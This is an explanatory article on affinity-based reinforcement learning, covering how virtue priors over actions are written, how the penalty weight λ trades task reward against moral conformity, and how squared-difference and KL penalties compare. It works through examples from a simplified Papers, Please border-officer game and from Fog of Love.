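# Regularising a reinforcement-learning policy toward a virtue prior: how the penalty weight trades task reward against moral conformity

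## Background: reward, policies and the idea of a virtue prior

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a software agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Affinity-based reinforcement learning also trains the agent to stay close to a chosen pattern of conduct. The designer specifies a fixed distribution over actions, called the prior, and the training objective penalises the agent for deviating from it. A prior that represents honest or compassionate conduct is a virtue prior. A weight, λ, multiplies the penalty, so a larger λ makes the agent conform more closely to the virtue but usually earn less reward. Researchers have proposed the method for agents that face moral dilemmas and have tested it in a few small environments, but they know much less about how much reward the agent loses by conforming.

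### An officer at the border

In the computer game *Papers, Please*, the player is an immigration officer in a fictional country. The officer earns a salary for judging entrants' documents correctly, loses money for mistakes, and has to cover rent, food and heating for a family. Some entrants offer bribes. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simplified version of the game as an environment for training artificial agents to be virtuous. This section uses that version to explain the basic terms.

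At any moment the agent is in a *state*, a description of its situation. The simplified game has three states: the office, the restaurant and the home. In each state the agent picks an *action*. The eight actions come in pairs: allow or deny an entrant, feed the family or not, heat the home or not, and accept or reject a bribe. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An officer whose policy gives accepting a bribe a probability of 0.3 will accept about three in ten. After each action the environment returns a new state and a number, the *task reward*, which in this case is money. The agent has no notion of immigration or hunger. Vishwanath and colleagues point out that it handles only numbers, and that the story is there to help people interpret what it does.

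An agent that considered only the next reward would perform badly, so the usual goal is to maximise the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a bribe pays 5 today, but detection brings a fine of 8 tomorrow. With γ = 0.9 and a 50% chance of detection, accepting is worth 5 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 1.4 more than refusing. If the chance of detection rises to 70%, the difference falls to about −0.04. An agent that cares only about money should therefore take the bribe in the first case and refuse it in the second, so its honesty depends on how likely it is to be caught.

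The agent does not know these sums in advance. It starts with a largely arbitrary policy, tries actions, observes the rewards that follow, and shifts probability toward the actions that led to higher returns. Maree's doctoral dissertation, *Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), describes the resulting difficulty as a choice between exploiting solutions already known to be good and exploring for better ones. The simplest way to explore is to act at random a small fraction of the time. In the border officer example, the agent explores by accepting some bribes to learn how much reward they bring.

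### Adding the prior

With a prior π0 in place, training no longer maximises the return alone. The general objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right] - \lambda\, D(\pi, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the expected discounted return, where r_t is the task reward at step t. D is some measure of how far the policy is from the prior. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, so the officer maximises expected return and takes bribes whenever that increases it. At a very large λ the reward hardly matters, and the officer does best by reproducing the prior.

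A policy trained with a very large penalty for departing from the prior reproduces the prior as written, which may fall short of the virtue. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest, as an example, a prior that favours honesty 95% of the time and loyalty 5% of the time. If loyalty here means taking money for the family's sake, an officer trained under such a penalty would still accept one bribe in twenty.

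A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same set of options:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In this example, P is an officer's policy and Q is the prior. The prior puts probability 0.95 on refusing a bribe and 0.05 on accepting it, while the officer decides by tossing a coin. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05), or about −0.32 + 1.15 = 0.83. It would be zero for an officer who matched the prior and about 3.0 for one who always accepted. KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, because swapping the two distributions changes the result, in this case to 0.49. In this literature, the divergence is measured from policy to prior.

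The weight λ converts that figure into units of task reward. If each bribe is a single decision worth 1.4, as in the first case above, the coin-tosser has an expected reward of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.83λ. At λ = 1 that leaves −0.13, less than the 0.07 that an officer who matches the prior gets with no penalty. With the same prior and bribe but λ = 0.1, the coin-tosser keeps about 0.62, and an officer who accepts every bribe does better still, with about 1.1.

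### Why a virtue?

Virtue ethics is one of the three major approaches in the philosophy of right conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) illustrates them with the case of someone who needs help. A utilitarian will point to the good consequences of helping, a deontologist to a moral rule that requires it, and a virtue ethicist to the fact that helping would be charitable. Virtue ethicists understand a virtue as a deeply settled disposition to notice, value, feel and choose in characteristic ways. Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, held that people acquire these dispositions by habit, becoming just by doing just acts. He also placed each virtue at a mean between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. The mean depends on the person. If ten pounds of food is too much and two too little, a trainer does not order six for everybody, since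 six would be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Some acts, such as theft, have no mean because no amount of them is right.

Virtue ethics first attracted reinforcement-learning researchers because of its emphasis on habit. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) argued that utilitarianism, the obvious match for a reward-maximising agent, has no account of learning, whereas virtue ethics accommodates both learning and the pursuit of value. Vishwanath and colleagues added the standard objections to rule-based and utilitarian ethics, that no one can write a rule for every situation and that calculating total utility may favour the majority and harm a few.

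*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) argues that rules encoded as constraints tend to fail when a situation is ambiguous or conditions change, and that they produce compliance without lasting habits. It also argues that a moral reward combines several values into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them and encourages the agent to increase that number in unintended ways. The paper instead seeks conduct that remains stable when incentives, partners or surroundings change, unlike that of the officer whose honesty depends on the chance of detection.

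A policy captures only part of what virtue ethics means by virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who deals honestly only from fear of being caught is not an honest person. Aristotle required that the agent choose virtuous acts for their own sake and from a firm character. A policy gives the probabilities of actions but no reasons for them. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge this, set aside consciousness and moral agency, and let the application determine what counts as a virtue in a machine. In this literature, "virtue" therefore means a stable tendency to act in a certain way, which is much less than Aristotle meant but can be measured.

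The analogy with the golden mean is weaker. Vishwanath and Omlin (2026), in *Fog of Love*, compare the prior to a role model and liken the agent's balance between prior and reward to a virtuous person's balance between extremes. But Aristotle's extremes are both vices, whereas one of the extremes here is the role model. An officer who settles halfway between an honest prior and the most profitable policy is corrupt some of the time, so the midpoint is not the right measure of honesty.

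The method may also not differ much from moral rewards, since the penalty and the task reward are terms in the same sum and λ sets how much of one offsets the other. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, observe that a reference policy in such an objective effectively acts as a shaping reward, an extra reward that steers learning. Ghasemi and Crowley themselves ask whether any of these mechanisms can avoid turning ethics back into a single number, and they leave the question open. The two approaches do clearly differ in what the designer has to specify. Writing "refuse 95% of bribes" is easier, and easier for an outsider to check, than deciding how many units of salary a refusal should be worth. But the designer still has to choose λ, and so has to decide how much task reward can offset a departure from the virtue prior.

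### From learning aid to character

The objective predates its moral use, and Galashov and colleagues cite versions of it going back to work by Todorov in 2007. Researchers in that line of research adopted it largely because agents that stay near a sensible reference can learn faster. The simplest reference is the uniform distribution, which gives every action the same probability. Penalising departures from it is equivalent, up to a constant, to rewarding randomness in the policy. This is called entropy regularisation, and it is used to stop an agent from settling too early on one action.

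Galashov and colleagues saw little reason to prefer uniform behaviour when there are very many possible actions. They trained a second policy, the default, alongside the agent and hid part of the situation from the default, such as the location of the goal. The default could then learn only behaviour that is useful whatever the goal, such as walking in the case of a simulated humanoid. On some tasks this sped up learning considerably. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019) calls the same object a "default or habitual policy" and notes that it can bring detailed prior knowledge into training. The habits were things like gait and had no moral content.

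An ethical use had appeared by then, in a somewhat different form. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, estimated a human policy from records of what people did and gave the agent extra rewards and penalties according to the KL divergence between its policy and the human one. Their reference policy was therefore based on ordinary behaviour, which may differ from the designer's idea of good behaviour that a virtue prior is based on.

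The affinity-based line of work begins with *Reinforcement Learning Your Way* (Maree and Omlin, 2022). Maree and Omlin noted that earlier regularisation methods aimed to improve training, whereas theirs aimed to characterise the agent. They were concerned that people could not tell what trained agents were doing. Most existing remedies analysed a policy after training, but they wanted to build in a simple tendency during training, such as a preference for right turns over left, which a non-expert could then state in a sentence. Their prior was the same in every state, and they measured departures from it by squared differences instead of KL divergence. Maree's dissertation applied the method to investment advice. It used five agents, each favouring certain kinds of asset according to a personality trait, and blended the five for each customer.

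The dissertation also repeats a common claim in this literature, that regularising a policy never harms convergence. Convergence means only that training settles, not that the agent then earns as much task reward as it would have without the penalty. Galashov and colleagues state that their penalised objective is not guaranteed to have the same solutions as the unpenalised one.

In the same year, Vishwanath and colleagues, including Maree and Omlin, made the move to virtues by proposing the border game. They also suggested letting the prior vary with the situation, so that it might call for bravery half the time when a relative is sick and more often when the relative is dying. Vishwanath and Omlin then built and tested a version of the game (published in 2024). They applied state-dependent priors to a simulated pizza-delivery round in Manhattan in 2025, and in 2026 turned to *Fog of Love*,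 a board game about a couple in which each player pursues personal traits such as gentleness while trying to keep the relationship satisfying.

Ghasemi and Crowley, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reviewed the approach in a workshop paper of December 2025, revised in April 2026. They called it a major step, but objected that the border-game experiment used a highly simplified setting with a single agent, that its results were sensitive to the combination of λ and π0, and that it did not report the trade-off between virtue and reward. Their central observation is that a virtue prior deliberately contains no information about the task. A habit of refusing bribes, for example, does not help the officer identify forged passports. The method's predecessor, by Galashov and colleagues, used a default policy learned from the agent's own behaviour on the tasks, so there was some reason to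 expect that staying near that policy would help. There is no such reason with a virtue prior, so findings about the earlier method do not necessarily apply to it.

Ghasemi and Crowley describe the weight as a dial between task competence and moral conformity, and ask future researchers to work out what is gained and lost at each setting. They suggest measuring, for example, "how increases in virtue affinity affect sample efficiency, asymptotic reward, or safe exploration". *Sample efficiency* is how much experience the agent needs to reach a given standard. For the officer, this is the number of working days before the documents come out right. *Asymptotic reward* is the income the policy earns once more training no longer changes it. *Safe exploration* concerns harm done while the agent is still learning, such as taking bribes, even if the finished policy takes none.

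The three need not improve or worsen together. A strong penalty might reduce the final income but still shorten training, if it steers the agent away from many useless trials. Ghasemi and Crowley ran no experiments on this and did not predict how any of the three would change. They offered the three as examples, and the list omits persistence when incentives change, which is the quality they value most in a virtue. They propose a separate measure for it.

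## The prior: writing a virtue as probabilities over actions

A virtue prior is a list of probabilities, one for each action open to the agent. A designer has to make several decisions to turn a word such as honesty into that list. Most of them arise in the prior of 95% honesty and 5% loyalty that Vishwanath and colleagues suggested for *Papers, Please*. They would call an agent that acts with those frequencies honest, compared with one trained to act more loyally. Honesty and loyalty are not among the officer's eight actions, so the designer has to decide that rejecting a bribe counts as honest and that accepting one for the family's sake counts as loyal.

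The designer also has to decide which actions the probabilities cover. If one distribution covered all eight actions, a probability of 0.95 on rejecting bribes would leave only 0.05 for admitting entrants, feeding the family and everything else, so an officer who followed it would reject bribes almost all the time. The figures make sense only for the choice between accepting and rejecting a bribe. Ghasemi and Crowley plan a similar restriction, applying the penalty only to designated subsets of actions and leaving the agent free to explore the rest. In the border game, this would keep the honesty prior from interfering with how the officer judges documents.

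### The same numbers in every state

The 95% prior is global, meaning that it sets the same target action frequencies in every state. Maree and Omlin began with global priors over the actions left, straight and right. In a toy problem, their agents learned to reach a destination on a map using only right turns. Vishwanath and colleagues give the example of a delivery van in Manhattan that prefers right turns because they are safer, even if the route is longer. Maree and Omlin's follow-up paper, *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models* (2022), makes explicit that the prior does not depend on the state and so gives the learned policy a single overall tendency.

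A global prior is easy to read and check because it may consist of only three numbers. It suits turns because a right turn is much the same manoeuvre at every junction. Moral actions vary more, yet a global prior with a 95% refusal rate applies that rate to both a tourist's small tip and a smuggler's payment.

The game *Fog of Love* is an extreme case. In each scene the players choose among three options, and Vishwanath and Omlin tried global priors such as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which favours option 1. Their environment generates the scenes at random, so option 1 may make a character gentler in one scene and harsher in the next. A preference for option 1 is therefore a habit without moral content. It can still help, because players often gain relationship points when they choose the same option, and two players who both favour option 1 will match more often.

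### Letting the situation set the numbers

A state-dependent prior, written π0(a|s), gives a separate list of action probabilities for each state s. An agent with such a prior could act honourably in some states and bravely in others.

Vishwanath and colleagues suggested that the agent be braver when a relative is dying than when one is sick, but did not say how much braver or which of the eight actions would be brave. If bravery meant risking arrest by taking a bribe to pay for medicine, the same act would be both brave and dishonest. The designer would then have to weigh the two virtues against each other separately for each state, perhaps setting the chance of accepting the bribe at 5% when the family is well, 50% when someone is sick and 80% when someone is dying. The global prior did not require these moral judgements.

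The number of judgements also grows quickly. If the officer's state records three levels of family health, three sizes of bribe and whether the entrant looks dangerous, there are already 18 situations to fill in. Vishwanath and colleagues suggested that a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the state, could choose the mixture of virtues. Ghasemi and Crowley warn that priors become harder to create as problems get more complex. In *Fog of Love*, each player observes 44 numbers, 21 of which can be any whole number from −50 to 50. Nobody could write a list for every state of that game, so Vishwanath and Omlin wrote a rule that computes each list when the agent needs it.

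### The rule in *Fog of Love*

Each player in the game receives numerical goals, such as gentleness +5, for some of six traits: discipline, curiosity, extraversion, sensitivity, gentleness and sincerity. The environment tracks the level of each trait and of satisfaction with the relationship. Each option in a scene may raise or lower some of these levels by one point. An episode lasts 100 scenes.

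The experimenter chooses which virtue the agent should favour. In each scene, the rule then works as follows:

1. Look up the player's goal for that virtue. If the goal is zero, express no preference.
2. Compare the current level with the goal. If the level has already reached the goal, express no preference.
3. Go through the three options in order and pick the first one that moves the level toward the goal. If none does, express no preference.
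4. Give the chosen option a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.2.

The agent incurs a penalty only when the rule finds a helpful option. In Vishwanath and Omlin's example, the goal is gentleness +5. Option 1 lowers sensitivity, option 2 raises gentleness but lowers satisfaction, and option 3 raises satisfaction. The rule picks option 2, so the prior over the three options is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). An agent whose policy is (0.32, 0.05, 0.63) would incur a large penalty because it gives option 2 a probability of only 0.05.

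The table applies the same steps to some further cases.

| Goal for gentleness | Current level | Change in gentleness from options 1, 2 and 3 | Resulting prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −2 | 0, +1, 0 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| +5 | −2 | +1, 0, +1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| +5 | +5 | 0, +1, 0 | no preference |
| +5 | +2 | 0, −1, 0 | no preference |
| −3 | 0 | +1, 0, −1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

In the second row, two options are equally gentle, and the rule favours option 1 only because it comes first. It would do so even if option 1 damaged the relationship and option 3 did not, because it checks only one virtue and ignores an option's other effects. An agent with several favoured virtues can therefore face a scene where an option that promotes one virtue sets back another, as Vishwanath and Omlin acknowledge. In the fourth row, the only relevant option makes the character less gentle, and the prior does not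 discourage it.

The last row is the strangest because goals in this game can be negative. A player may have to become less gentle, and a prior "for gentleness" then favours the harsh option. The rule therefore encourages faithfulness to an assigned character, whether or not that character is good. Vishwanath and Omlin defend their use of the word "virtue" by citing the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that virtues belong to particular social practices. Chess, for example, has virtues such as analytic skill and competitive intensity. On that view, playing an assigned character well could be a virtue within a role-playing game. The argument is much less convincing for an agent that deals with real people, because few would accept harshness as a form of gentleness just because the agent had been given a negative goal.

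### How much of the task the prior contains

Ghasemi and Crowley describe virtue priors as "intentionally task agnostic", meaning that a prior cannot earn the task reward on its own. One way to check whether a published prior fits this description is to consider how much of the task an agent would complete if it copied the prior exactly and never learned from reward.

The right-turn prior passes, because a van that chose its turns at those frequencies without looking at a map would wander around Manhattan. The honesty prior also passes, since refusing bribes doesn't help with forged passports. The compassion prior in the border game is less clear. Vishwanath and colleagues describe the agent's main goal as keeping the family alive on the salary, so a prior that favours feeding the family would by itself achieve part of that goal.

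The *Fog of Love* rule overlaps with the task much more. The environment rewards the agent with +1 for an option that moves a trait toward its goal and −1 for an option that moves it away, and the rule looks up these same goals in its first step. Suppose the goal is gentleness +5, the level starts at zero, and each scene offers one option that adds a point and two that don't change it. An agent that copied the prior would gain 0.6 of a point per scene on average, so it would reach the goal after eight or nine scenes out of 100 without learning anything from reward.

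The prior covers only part of the task. A player can have several trait goals and always has a satisfaction goal of 30, and reaching that goal depends partly on choosing the same options as the partner. The prior and the reward can also disagree within a scene. In Vishwanath and Omlin's example, option 2 adds a point of gentleness and removes a point of satisfaction. If the reward counts satisfaction in the same way as a trait, the net reward is 0 for option 2 and 1 for option 3, yet the prior favours option 2.

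In the experiments, agents with these priors achieved more of the game's goals than agents without them, but the priors contained information about those goals, which may explain some of the improvement. An honesty prior gives the border officer no comparable help with documents, so the *Fog of Love* result is weak evidence that an officer with that prior would also do better at the job.

### Where the probabilities come from

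All the priors above are hand-written, which requires a person who can say which actions express the virtue in each kind of state and how often the agent should take them. Other people can read a hand-written prior, which is a great advantage. But it covers only the situations its designer thought of, and its exact numbers are often arbitrary. Vishwanath and Omlin offer 0.6 and 0.2 as an example and do not derive them from anything about gentleness.

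Researchers have looked for ways to learn the numbers instead, most obviously by recording people doing the task well and estimating a policy from the recordings. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) object in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* that such demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, may not carry over to new situations, and do not necessarily show how important it is to avoid certain actions. If no officer in the recordings strikes an entrant, the data do not show whether striking one is forbidden or just never came up. A prior learned this way is also no longer task-agnostic, because recordings of good officers show how to check documents as well as how to be honest.

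In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin tried to avoid both the expense and the overlap by using records of people pursuing many other aims. To train a shopping robot, for instance, a designer could use data on people walking around any commercial district, which are easier to obtain than data on people shopping in a supermarket. Of these methods, theirs comes closest to a task-agnostic prior learned from data. It relies on most people behaving ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing.

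Many ordinary choices have nothing to do with ethics, so Wu and Lin used thresholds to pick out the ones that do. The agent receives a penalty when it favours an action more than people do and people almost never take that action. It receives a bonus when it favours an action less than people do and people take it very often. In all other cases the human data have no effect. The method therefore treats near-unanimity as a sign of ethical importance. But people also agree almost unanimously about matters of convenience, such as not walking into walls, and a bad practice can be nearly universal in one place. If every officer at a border post takes bribes, this method would reward the agent for taking them too.

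The way Wu and Lin convert records into probabilities makes agreement look stronger than it is. For each state, they count how often people took each action and subtract the average count, which gives a score Δ for each action. The scores in a state therefore add up to zero, which reduces their formula for the probability of action a to

$$P_{\text{human}}(a) = \frac{k^{\Delta_a}}{\sum_b k^{\Delta_b}}, \qquad k = \frac{C}{1-C}$$

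where C is the confidence placed in the records, set to 0.95 in their experiments. Suppose there are two actions in a state, and people took the first three times and the second once. The average count is 2, so the scores are +1 and −1. The first action gets a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the second a weight of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. After scaling, the first has a probability of about 99.7%. A three-to-one majority has become near-certainty, because the formula assumes that each state has a single best action and treats every record as evidence about which one it is. For moral questions on which decent people differ, that assumption is hard to defend.

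The experiments did not test the assumption that most people are ethical, because they used no real human data. In one experiment, a robot fetches milk across a 10-by-10 room containing 16 babies, five of them crying. Wu and Lin generated the "human" behaviour from random walks that followed two written rules, each with probability 0.95, so the learned prior was in effect hand-written. The rules were not to step on quiet babies and to comfort crying babies when next to them.

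Ghasemi and Crowley hope that agents can learn dispositions by observing others who are not fully virtuous, and the milk experiment bears on whether this is possible. In their proposal, human demonstrations, selected datasets or simple programmed teachers could offer coarse guidance such as "avoid clearly harmful actions", which the agent would refine through its own interactions. Wu and Lin's trained robot did comfort more crying babies than the simulated humans did. But those humans wandered at random and helped only the babies they happened to pass, so a robot that planned its route could easily do better. The experiment's data also came from clean rules. With real exemplars, a learner needs a way to tell a teacher's virtues from the teacher's faults, and Ghasemi and Crowley do not provide one.

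Al Nahian and colleagues took their moral information from text, using a classifier that sorts descriptions of behaviour into normative (in keeping with a society's norms) and non-normative. They trained it on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so every example is already labelled. The classifier correctly sorted up to 90% of descriptions from the comic, and 83% and 85% of those in two other collections of text. It gives each action a score for each category. One version of the method multiplies the policy's own score for an action by the difference between these two scores before the agent chooses. A designer who wanted a prior in the sense of π0 would have to convert the classifier's scores into probabilities.

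This approach needs no demonstrations of the task, but it does need a written description of every action the agent might take. Al Nahian and colleagues paid 50 people to write these descriptions and kept three for each action in their text-based games. The classifier's scores were often odd. On average, it rated annoying one's teammates as more normative (0.345 normative, 0.218 non-normative) than walking south (0.279 and 0.365). The scores also depended on wording. In a game about a superhero and a bank robbery, one of the three sets of descriptions led the classifier to label some good actions as bad and some bad ones as good, and the agent trained on that set behaved well in some ways and badly in others.

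### Can a fixed distribution be wise?

Practical wisdom was Aristotle's term for the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. Vishwanath and colleagues quote his remark that it concerns particulars, "which become familiar from experience". He therefore thought the young lack it. A designer, however, writes a prior before the agent has any experience. Making the prior state-dependent helps only with the differences the designer foresaw, such as sickness and dying.

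A prior written as probabilities also fails to separate judgement from chance. If the prior gives bravery a probability of 50% when a relative is sick, an officer who tosses a coin each day satisfies it. A wise officer might also be brave on half of those days, but would choose the days on which bravery was needed. Both officers fit the prior equally well because the state omits the details that distinguish those days from the others.

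Vishwanath and Omlin compare the prior to a role model, which suggests an answer. The agent also learns from its environment and need not follow the role model completely, just as people adapt an admired person's example to their own circumstances. But the agent learns from experience through task reward. A border officer trained this way learns which bribes are most profitable and departs from the honest prior mainly when offered those bribes. A wise person would depart from a rule when it gave the wrong moral answer. The agent would depart in the same cases only if the reward already measured what is good, and then the designer would have less need of a virtue prior.

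Ghasemi and Crowley propose priors that people can update, so that an agent's traits stay stable while norms change. This answers part of the objection, since a designer who finds that the prior handles a situation badly can correct it. They list constructing and revising priors as open problems, and do not specify who would revise them or on what evidence. The choice of evidence matters a lot. Suppose the prior asks for 95% refusal, but the trained officer, drawn by the money, refuses only 85% of bribes. If the designers reset the prior to match observed conduct, the next officer will probably settle below 85%, and a series of reasonable-looking updates could remove most of the honesty. Basing revisions on human judgements of individual decisions would avoid this, but people would have to keep reviewing the decisions.

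### Whose virtues?

Someone has to choose the virtues. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) found that most of the surveyed algorithms do not specify who decides what is right. The rest give that decision to the developer, a cooperating or expert human, or a team of humans and machines. The review also discusses letting users set the ethics themselves, but warns that this customisation could make a system tiresome to use. If developers choose instead, their application may affect thousands of people who do not share their biases.

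Even the 95% prior has this difficulty. It ranks honesty toward the state far above loyalty to one's family, and people from a tradition that puts family duties first might want very different numbers. Learning the prior from data still requires choosing whose norms it reflects. Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier reflects how an exemplary child would have behaved in Western society when the comics were made, and they claim only to align an agent with the norms of a given group. Vishwanath and Omlin note that Aristotle drew his virtues from Athenian aristocrats and did not apply them to women or slaves. They hold the engineers who build an agent responsible for reflecting on its virtues.

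Ghasemi and Crowley want researchers to draw on more traditions. They connect the Confucian idea of *ren* with obligations that depend on a person's role, and the Daoist idea of *wu-wei* with minimal and reversible interventions. The two would lead to quite different priors. A prior for *ren* would have to vary with the state, including who the other person is, such as a parent or a stranger. *Wu-wei* might need only one rule for all states, to favour the action that changes least, although the designer would still have to define how much each action changes.

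They do not expect people to agree on concepts such as justice and dignity, which communities interpret differently, but they ask benchmark designers to state their value choices openly. This gives outsiders something definite to dispute. Hand-written priors suit this purpose well because a 0.95 is far easier for most people to read than a classifier's weights. Openness does not tell the designer whose objection should prevail, however. Publishing the numbers would also not be enough. In the border game, somebody also decided that taking a bribe for one's family is a form of loyalty, and a reader could not find that decision in the figures 95 and 5.

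## The penalty: squared difference and KL divergence

A prior affects training only through a formula that measures the gap between prior and policy. Researchers in the affinity line have used or proposed two: the squared difference in probability for each action, and the KL divergence. The choice between them determines whether a large enough reward can ever lead the agent to an action that the prior rules out.

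### The two formulas

Maree and Omlin compare the policy with the prior one action at a time:

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\pi(a_j) - \pi_0(a_j)\right]^2$$

M is the number of actions. For an officer who can only accept or refuse a bribe, with a prior of 0.05 on accepting, the formula reduces to (p − 0.05)², where p is the officer's probability of accepting. The penalty is about 0.20 for an officer who accepts half the time and about 0.90 for one who always accepts.

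Vishwanath and colleagues proposed the KL divergence for priors that vary with the state. In a state s, the penalty is

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_{a} \pi(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}$$

and training averages it over the states the agent visits. Their paper prints the sum as running over states instead of actions, as does Maree's dissertation. Taken literally, that sum would not compare the officer's options with one another, so the version above is almost certainly what they meant.

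After the proposal, Vishwanath and Omlin still used a squared penalty for the state-dependent priors in *Fog of Love*. Their paper also contains a slip, because its formula for global priors omits the square. Without the square, the positive and negative differences cancel because both sets of probabilities add up to one, so every policy has a penalty of zero. The state-dependent formula that follows includes the square.

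A more consequential error is that Maree and Omlin call their objective a special case of entropy regularisation and rely on an existing derivation for that method. With a uniform prior, the squared penalty becomes (Σπ² − 1/M)/M, not the entropy bonus that the KL penalty gives. Proofs about entropy or KL regularisation therefore do not automatically apply to the penalty that the affinity experiments mostly used.

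### The best policy for a single decision

The difference is easiest to see when the agent makes one decision and knows what each action is worth. Under the KL penalty, it maximises the expected reward Σπ(a)r(a) minus λ times the divergence. Consider the policy

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\lambda}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r(a) = λ log[Zπ\*(a)/π0(a)]. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

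$$\lambda \log Z - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second term is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. π\* multiplies each prior probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

For the squared penalty, imagine moving a little probability from one action to another. At the best policy no such move helps, so r(a_j) − (2λ/M)[π(a_j) − π0(a_j)] must have the same value for every action the agent takes. Because the probabilities add up to one, this gives

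$$\pi(a_j) = \pi_0(a_j) + \frac{M}{2\lambda}\left[r(a_j) - \bar r\right]$$

where r̄ is the plain average of the rewards. The shift is linear in r/λ. If the formula produces a negative probability, the agent gives that action zero and divides the rest among the remaining actions by the same rule. With two actions, this amounts to clipping the result to between 0 and 1.

Suppose accepting a bribe earns a reward of 1 and refusing earns 0, and the prior again gives accepting a probability of 0.05. The officer under the KL penalty then accepts with probability 0.05e^(1/λ) / (0.05e^(1/λ) + 0.95), and the officer under the squared penalty accepts with probability 0.05 + 0.5/λ, capped at 1.

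| λ | Acceptance under KL | Acceptance under the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 1 |

A bribe's effect depends only on its ratio to λ, so a bribe of 2 at λ = 2 has the same effect as a bribe of 1 at λ = 1. In a longer task, an estimate of the action's long-term value replaces r.

λ multiplies a different quantity in each column of the table, so the table does not show that KL is simply the stricter method. For small departures from the prior, the KL penalty is about 10.5 times the squared-difference penalty with the prior used here, but only about twice as large with a prior that splits its probability evenly between two actions. There is no fixed conversion between the two, so a designer who switches penalties has to choose λ again.

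The ratio varies because KL is more sensitive to changes in rare actions. The squared penalty is 0.01 both for an officer who accepts 15% of bribes under a 5% prior and for one who accepts 55% under a 45% prior. The KL penalty is 0.070 for the first officer and 0.020 for the second. For moral conduct, KL seems closer to ordinary judgement, because the first officer has tripled a rare vice while the second was already taking nearly half the bribes offered.

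Under the KL penalty, the policy also keeps some probability on every action to which the prior gives positive probability. The squared-penalty officer takes every bribe once λ falls below about 0.53, but the KL officer still refuses occasionally at any positive λ. If likely detection makes the bribe worth −1, then at λ = 1 the squared-penalty officer refuses every time, whereas the KL officer still accepts about 2% of bribes. An officer who refuses every bribe is more honest than the prior and still incurs a small penalty of 0.0025λ under squared difference or 0.051λ under KL.

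Because the squared-difference penalty is divided by M, the number of listed actions, adding irrelevant actions weakens it. The border game has eight actions, of which only two concern bribes. Suppose a designer lists all eight for the office and gives the other six a prior of zero, and the officer never takes those six because they are useless there. The officer faces the same choice as before, but M has risen from 2 to 8, so each penalty is a quarter as large. At λ = 5, the officer now accepts 45% of bribes instead of 15%. Adding these actions doesn't change the KL penalty, which contains no M.

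### When the prior gives an action no probability

If the prior gives an action zero probability and the policy gives it any positive probability, the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite, and so is the KL penalty. In the solution, the prior probability multiplies the other terms, so the action's probability stays at zero for any positive λ, however large the reward. A squared penalty would be finite here, so a large enough reward could outweigh it.

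In the first affinity paper, Maree and Omlin gave an agent on a grid the prior [0, 0.6, 0.4] for turning left, going straight and turning right, with a squared penalty and λ = 2. Suppose a left turn at some junction is worth 1 more than either alternative. With a KL penalty, the agent would still never turn left. With the squared penalty, the best policy turns left 50% of the time, goes straight 35% of the time and turns right 15% of the time. Even if the left turn is worth only 0.1 more, the best policy turns left 5% of the time. Maree and Omlin report that their trained agent never turned left, but the squared penalty did not guarantee this.

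Zeros also appear in the priors of their investment agents, where they came from a calculation. Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Can Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Manage Prosperity Your Way?*, trained five agents to divide a monthly sum among savings, property, stocks, luxuries and mortgage repayments, again with a squared penalty and λ = 2. Expert ratings gave each investment a score from −1 to 1 for how well it suited each of five personality traits. The published priors match a rule that sets every negative score to zero and rescales the rest. For the extraversion agent, luxuries scored −0.07, close to indifference, and mortgage repayments scored −0.52. Both became zero, and stocks received all the probability. This loses some information under a squared penalty, but under KL it would have turned near-indifference into an absolute ban and left the extraversion agent with nothing to learn,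 because only one policy would have had a finite penalty.

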